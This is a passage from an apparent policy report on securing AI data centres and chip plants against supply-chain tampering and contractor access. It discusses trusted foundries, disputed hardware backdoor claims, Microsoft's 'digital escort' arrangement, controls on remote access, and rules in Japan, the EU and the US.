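Since 2004 the US Defense Department has tried to avoid much of this inspection by choosing chip suppliers that it trusts. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits companies for each stage of chipmaking, from design and masks to packaging and testing. Under the rule quoted in DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, integrated circuits made specially for military use in certain important systems must come from an accredited supplier. There were 83 accredited suppliers in September 2023, according to the defence industry association NDIA (2023).

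The scheme covers only a small part of what the military buys. In 2023 a panel of 27 experts under Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, reported that the vast majority of military chips were ordinary commercial products from outside the trusted supply chain (Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*). At the time, the department had no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nanometres, which excludes the technology used for modern AI chips. The panel also found that the scheme mainly protects secrets. It relies on an unverified assumption that commercial factories prevent tampering.

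The alternative is to use commercial factories and check their production records. Modern plants already record almost every step, so outside analysts could look for an unexplained delay, which might have given someone time to tamper, or for a batch that the factory handled differently. The Pentagon called this "quantifiable assurance". The panel supported the idea but called the name a misnomer, because nobody can measure assurance. It wanted both approaches, since cleared staff can keep a design secret and analysts can use the records to detect changes to it.

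Coleman's panel rated mask and wafer production as the stages where tampering was least likely, because it would be extremely difficult to alter a leading-edge process unnoticed. It considered design, packaging and testing riskier, yet the department had concentrated on the factory. The ranking is based on expert judgement rather than a count of attacks. If the ranking is right, the government later pulled back from one of the riskier stages. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cancelled or paused the awards in its advanced packaging programme, although nine of the 49 subsidised plant projects cover assembly, testing or packaging.

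The Pentagon has been slow to move away from its trusted foundry model. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the Pentagon had missed a January 2021 deadline for its new security standards. Since June 2025, the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) has let military bodies choose among accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" and other approved risk-based methods. Custom chips must still come from accredited suppliers when they are available.

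None of this applies to the commercial chips in a private data centre. But a large chip designer could ask its factory for the same production records, and a large cloud company could ask the designer whether anyone had checked them. Factories seem likely to resist, because sharing proprietary data was one of the main obstacles in the Pentagon's pilot project.

### Three disputed claims

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, a Californian company. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their statements. Outside investigators hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg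 stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. If the chips had reached 30 companies, at least one should have turned up in eight years, because any researcher who found it would become famous. The German laptop test shows that such an attack is feasible and that a clean inspection proves little, but it isn't evidence that this one happened. The story is probably wrong in its main claims, though tampering with a few boards is harder to rule out.

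The second claim comes from a Reuters report of May 2025. Two unnamed people said that American experts had taken apart Chinese solar inverters and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that were not listed in the product documents. They said the experts had also found similar devices in batteries. Reuters did not learn how many there were or who had made them, and nobody has published photographs or a technical report. Manufacturers have innocent reasons to fit radios, such as remote repairs. The Energy Department told Reuters that undisclosed functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them.

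Other publications then made this one report look like several. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) states that "backdoors" are "periodically identified" in Chinese energy components, citing only the Reuters article. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* later quoted this statement as a separate warning. There is better evidence that remote access can be dangerous without any hidden radio. In November 2024, some Chinese-made inverters in the United States stopped working during a commercial dispute between two suppliers. The government's ban on new models of certain foreign inverters is therefore easier to justify by their remote connections than by the radio story.

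The third claim is that Chinese transformers contain back doors. Harris and Harris say such devices "are known to have been installed" in them, but they link to a story from CBN, a Christian television network. The claim seems to be based on a Chinese transformer that federal officials seized in 2019 on its way to a substation in Colorado. The government has never published what it found. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council assessed that China's position as the leading supplier of advanced grid equipment created cyber risks, but that is a judgement about dependence and doesn't confirm a hidden device.

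The claim now matters to AI companies. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* cites import records showing that an affiliate of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought in at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers, weighing 2,218 tonnes in total, for its data centre in Memphis. xAI also had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its only reply to The Daily Beast was "Legacy Media Lies". The records are good evidence of where the transformers came from, but neither Oligarch Watch nor The Daily Beast reports that anyone found a device in them.

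A transformer is mostly steel, copper and oil, and can't run malicious code. That risk is in the electronics attached to it, such as temperature monitors and voltage controls, which an owner can inspect, disconnect from outside networks or replace. A deliberate weakness in the windings would be harder to find and would look like poor workmanship. The delay in replacing a failed unit is better documented than any of these threats. American manufacturers can take about three years to deliver one.

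### One supplier for most controllers

According to Harris and Harris, the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, the chips that monitor servers. They say its chips are in every Nvidia DGX server, though in the newer Blackwell systems the controller is a separate module, which should make it easier to replace. The controllers can read the firmware that connects the hardware to the operating system. A hidden fault in one ASPEED product could therefore affect otherwise unrelated data centres.

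Harris and Harris say that Americans should expect China to be targeting ASPEED already. This is reasonable, but they give no public evidence that China has succeeded. The known problems are ordinary mistakes. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency warned that hackers were exploiting a flaw in controller firmware from AMI, an American company. Prompt updates and a separate, closed network for the controllers would have helped, but a ban on Taiwanese chips would not have.

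Harris and Harris want a simple American-made replacement that outsiders can easily audit, with government purchase guarantees to create demand. Until then, they want suppliers to disclose where their controllers come from and to use more than one source, including for firmware. Disclosure would cost little, and large cloud companies could demand it now.

### Whether only full control is safe

A former intelligence official, comparing AI with other programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, told Harris and Harris that only control from the mine to final installation was a guaranteed defence. The official is right that inspection is no guarantee, because none of the methods above can prove that a complex part is clean, least of all when the saboteur is a country that makes much of the supply. Harris and Harris add that some sabotage techniques can defeat screening, but they redacted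 the details.

Full control of the supply chain wouldn't guarantee security either. American intelligence agencies vet all their staff and have still had foreign spies among them. Coleman's panel thought it reasonable to assume that cleared workers had not sabotaged the chips they made, but "impossible to prove". Taking over the supply chain would replace foreign suppliers with a very large number of new American employees, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit any of them.

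A fully American supply of chips, transformers, cables and everything else would also be enormously expensive. National Academies experts concluded that neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers could afford to maintain their own leading-edge chip plants. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 49 chip projects, but this money supports commercial plants that still buy machines from the Netherlands and chemicals from Japan. The Pentagon's programme to prepare Intel's newest process for military customers took almost five years to reach tested prototypes, according to Intel (2026). Building the full American supply would probably take decades, and an AI company that waited for it would fall far behind competitors that didn't wait.

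An owner can instead design the site so that one bad part does limited harm. Boeing's 777 airliner runs its main flight-control calculations on processors from three different makers, so that a design fault in one can't take control of the aircraft. Doing the same for AI chips would at least double their cost, but it could make sense for the controllers that run the cooling. A thermal switch with no software can shut down overheating equipment regardless of the controller's commands.

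Buying controllers from several suppliers reduces the risk of losing every server at once but can increase the risk of theft. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that if chips vary in design, an attacker who defeats one design reaches only a fraction of them. Suppose that each of two controller suppliers independently has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that both are compromised, in which case the owner could lose every server at once, is only 0.25 per cent. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 5 per cent with one supplier to almost 10 per cent with two, and a thief may need only one way in to copy the model weights. An owner who mainly fears sabotage should therefore mix suppliers. One who mainly fears theft may do better with one well-inspected type of controller on the machines that hold the weights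 and a mixture everywhere else.

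## Controlling contractors after the site opens

Technicians keep replacing parts in a chip plant or data centre for as long as it runs. If a campus has one million optical transceivers and 1 per cent of them fail each year, technicians would fit about 27 new ones a day, as well as servers, pumps and batteries. Any replacement part could have been tampered with, and any visitor could be a spy. The KGB bugged typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow long after it was built. An owner who watches the builders for two years loses much of the benefit if a service company can then send whoever is free.

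Some contractors work on the equipment remotely. Suppliers of cooling equipment, backup power and building-control software often keep a permanent connection to their products so they can spot a failing pump or install an update. Anyone who steals a supplier's login gets the same connection. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that an attacker who compromised these systems could "essentially shut down all those computers". According to the same article, one company, Salute, provides services to 80 per cent of the world's data-centre operators, so one dishonest or hacked service company could affect many sites.

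### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. The department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle this data, but Microsoft's engineers worked all over the world, so the company had staffing firms hire Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", to supervise the foreign engineers.

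An engineer in China took on a repair request, and an escort in the United States joined the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent the commands and the escort pasted them into the government system, so Microsoft could say that its foreign staff had no direct access.

The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. In January 2025 Insight Global, one of the staffing firms, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour that mainly required a Secret clearance and listed some technical skills as only "nice to have". The firm's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. One escort told ProPublica that the team trusted the engineers not to be malicious but "really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that escorts would not notice a malicious script with an innocent name. He thought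 such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and he saw value in having an escort witness the recorded session. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president, said training and audit logs left minimal risk.

Microsoft chose escorts to save money. Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with the government, told ProPublica that defence officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud, but that Microsoft thought this would cost too much. Crowley also argued that officials didn't know who had written the code in other companies' products, so the cloud deserved no stricter treatment. His point is fair for software in general, but a supplier can test finished software before releasing it, whereas a command pasted into a live system takes effect at once.

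Microsoft could probably have afforded better escorts. Fifty full-time escorts at $18 an hour cost about $1.9 million a year, while 50 engineers at $200,000 each would cost $10 million. Microsoft's federal cloud business was worth billions. The actual cost would have been higher than $10 million, because Microsoft also used other staffing firms and no group of 50 engineers understands every part of a cloud.

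### Why the arrangement passed review

Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, which was true in a narrow sense. Its 125-page security plan of February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, described "escorted access" in several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. Microsoft wrote that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel", but didn't mention that some of those people were foreigners working abroad. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, accepted the plan. Microsoft said its earlier plans had used similar wording.

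The government also relied on an outside assessor, Kratos, which Microsoft chose and paid. Microsoft demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied that clients could buy its approval and said its job was to determine whether companies documented their security controls accurately. By that test, an escort system could pass if it worked as described, even if the escorts did not understand the work they supervised.

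In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained about the escorts to a Pentagon hotline and several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three other people, closed the case that August and passed the information to managers. When ProPublica asked about the escorts a year later, a DISA spokesperson contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who knew about them, according to ProPublica. John Sherman, the Defense Department's former chief information officer, blamed the failure on "not asking the perfect question", but asking which countries the support staff worked in would have been enough.

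Reviewers can also approve a product despite doubts about it. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, had authorised another Microsoft service for sensitive data even though its reviewers lacked confidence in the service's security.

### What the Pentagon changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud three days after the article appeared. It confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in its cloud for civilian agencies, and later suggested that it would stop using engineers in China there too.

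In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern. According to ProPublica, this was milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract. Hegseth also ordered an outside audit of the programme, at no cost to taxpayers, and an investigation into whether the escorted work had harmed the department's systems, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. All the department's software suppliers had to end any Chinese involvement in its cloud. A year after the original article, the Pentagon would still not say whether its investigation had found anything. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers misused their access, but the escorts could easily have missed any misuse.

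New Pentagon rules in September 2025 barred staff from adversary countries and required escorts to be "technically qualified" in the system they give engineers access to, according to ProPublica. Companies must log the names of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country, the commands run and the settings changed. Engineers in other countries can still work under escort, although Hegseth had written in July that no foreign engineer should maintain the department's systems. NIST had long recommended qualified escorts for maintenance on government premises, but nobody had enforced this for remote work.

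Congress then put a ban into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law that December. It covers direct and indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Summaries of the act disagree about whom it bars. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* and ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* describe a ban on people in those countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on their citizens, even under American supervision. Representative Elise Stefanik had proposed that wording in September, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025). A citizenship test would exclude a Chinese citizen working in Seattle but not an Indian citizen working in Shanghai, and a location test would do the reverse.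 The committee's summary is probably the better guide, but a contractor should check the act itself before reassigning staff.

As the act required, the Pentagon's inspector general began an audit of cloud contractors in countries of concern (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors*, 2026). It announced the audit in March 2026 and does not seem to have published a final report by early December.

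The new logs will help only if someone reviews them. Edwards's *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO told the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement their monitoring of cloud systems, including collecting and reviewing audit logs. A month later the Pentagon suspended a plan to require independent cybersecurity assessments of contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information, citing the burden on small companies. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) notes that contractors must still assess themselves.

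### What an escort has to understand

An escort who doesn't understand a contractor's work can watch it but can't judge it. For this reason, watchers under the American rules for secure building sites abroad were trained in the building trades as well as in surveillance. Erickson objected that often only the people who work on a cloud service know enough to fix it, but checking a repair takes less knowledge than designing one. A competent reviewer can often see that a script affects systems unrelated to the fault, even if they couldn't write the script.

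An owner can also make the escort's job easier. An engineer can read the script the day before and run it on a test copy of the system. The owner can limit a session to a list of approved commands, or have the supplier advise while the owner's staff do the work. During visits in person, someone escorting a technician to a power cabinet should know which card the technician came to replace and check that no other card has changed.

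### Controlling remote access

The owner should first list every support route into the site. *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies, recommends starting with the most important systems and with outside connections that can change settings. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and switchgear. Network diagrams won't show every route, so staff also have to read the warranties and look for modems that suppliers installed themselves.

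Next, the owner should switch off remote access by default, as WilmerHale advises. This may delay the discovery of faults, because a supplier that monitors hundreds of similar machines may notice a problem before the owner does. The owner can keep much of the benefit of that monitoring by letting the equipment send readings out but not receive commands. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controls, recommends outbound-only traffic in its summary of guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies in several other countries.

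When a supplier needs to log in, someone on site should approve the session for a named engineer, a particular machine and a stated task. The approver should be able to judge whether the task makes sense. Keeping one approver on duty around the clock takes about five people. At $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year, which is trivial for a campus that costs billions.

The system should then record the session, store the recording where the supplier can't alter it, and end the session at a set time. Four two-hour sessions a month would keep a connection open about 1 per cent of the time. An intruder already inside the supplier's network could wait for one of those sessions, so a person still has to watch them.

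The owner should also separate the building controls from the computers, so that a stolen login for the cooling system doesn't give access to model weights. In 2013 hackers stole about 40 million payment-card numbers from the American retailer Target after getting into its network with a refrigeration contractor's login. Separation also stops a tenant's infected server from reaching the cooling system. WilmerHale also recommends keeping power, door security and fire safety on separate networks. TrendAI, which sells security products, plausibly warns that building controls may get less scrutiny when developers hurry to meet demand for AI computing. Separating networks is much easier before the equipment is running.

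Finally, the owner should test whether the site can run without the supplier. Staff can disconnect every outside link to one hall for a weekend, ideally before the expensive chips arrive, and see what stops. They may find that a controller needs to contact its maker to renew a licence, or that only the supplier knows a password. If the site passes this test, the owner can cut off a supplier it suspects. The African Union reportedly felt unable to protest to China partly because Chinese technicians kept its systems running.

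### What governments require

Japan screens some maintenance contracts before work begins. Under a 2022 economic security law, in operation since May 2024, the government designates important companies in sectors such as electricity, water, telecoms and finance. These companies must file a plan before installing certain critical equipment or outsourcing its maintenance. The plan names the contractor, gives details of its major shareholders and its directors' nationalities, and covers subcontractors too. The responsible minister normally has 30 days to examine the plan, can extend that to four months, and can order changes or stop the deal. In an emergency, the company can act first and report afterwards.

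The European Union's NIS2 directive makes important companies responsible for managing the security risks from their direct suppliers. A more detailed 2024 regulation allows cloud and data-centre companies to let service providers connect only after an authorisation request and for a set period, such as the length of a maintenance job. That closely matches the good practice above, but no official checks the supplier in advance. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to sell connected products with secure default settings and normally to provide security updates for at least five years.

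The main American rule for private companies is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025. It limits vendor, employment and investment deals that give access to sensitive data on enough Americans, for example 10,000 people for health or financial records and 100 for human genomes. The limits apply to deals with companies that are at least half-owned from China or another country of concern, with those companies' foreign staff abroad, and with people who live mainly in those countries. A Chinese citizen living in Texas is generally not covered. The programme bans these deals if they give access to human genomic data above the threshold. Deals that involve only other kinds of data can go ahead if the American company meets federal security requirements designed to keep the data out of the other party's reach. The company must also have its compliance audited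 every year.

| Rule | When the check happens | Reach over AI data centres and chip plants |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's infrastructure screening | Before the maintenance contract starts | Does not list chip making, and covers a data centre only through a designated company |
| EU cybersecurity rules | Continuously, by the operator | Larger data-centre companies and chip plants, but the detailed 2024 rules leave out chip plants and in-house data centres |
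| US Data Security Program | Before the deal, by the company, then every year | Only where a deal gives access to enough sensitive data |

Under the American programme, a Chinese firm that repaired servers holding 20,000 patients' records would need careful restrictions. The same firm could probably service a cooling system on a separate network without them, because it would see no personal data, even though it could shut down the whole hall. The programme's list of sensitive data also omits model weights. Japan's approach is better suited to preventing sabotage because it starts with the equipment. But it concentrates on who owns and runs the contractor, so an American company that used engineers in China, as Microsoft did, might still pass.

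### Servicing chip-making machines

Chip plants depend even more on their suppliers after opening. Toolmakers such as ASML keep engineers at or near their customers' plants, supply parts that nobody else makes, and diagnose some faults remotely. In October 2022, US export controls disrupted this help in China by requiring Americans to have a licence to support advanced chip production there, including by servicing machines. Within days, American toolmakers reportedly withdrew staff from Chinese plants, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. The plants lost some of the people who knew how to keep their existing machines running.

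The restrictions also affect companies from friendly countries. Samsung and SK Hynix used to have open-ended American permission to bring controlled tools and parts into their Chinese plants. The US government withdrew that permission at the end of 2025, and both companies now need annual licences to keep those plants supplied.

A toolmaker may be able to shut down a machine remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML could do this to its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. That might reassure US officials, but a plant's owner has to consider who else could gain access to the shutdown control.

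In August 2018 staff at TSMC connected a new machine to its network without scanning it first, and a virus from the machine stopped chip plants. Production took about three days to recover fully, and TSMC at first expected to lose about 3 per cent of that quarter's revenue. The industry later adopted a security standard for new chip-making equipment, SEMI E187, which a buyer can write into its purchase contracts. A service engineer's laptop or a replacement control computer needs the same scan as a new machine.

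Theft is harder to prevent, because a toolmaker's engineer may need to see how the plant uses the machine. The plant can limit a session to fault logs, hide the recipe and lend the engineer one of its own laptops. If a remote session shows controlled settings to an engineer in Japan, American law treats this as an export to Japan, which may need a licence. Unlike Microsoft's escorts, a chip plant's own engineers use these machines every day and can tell when a visitor asks for more than the repair requires.
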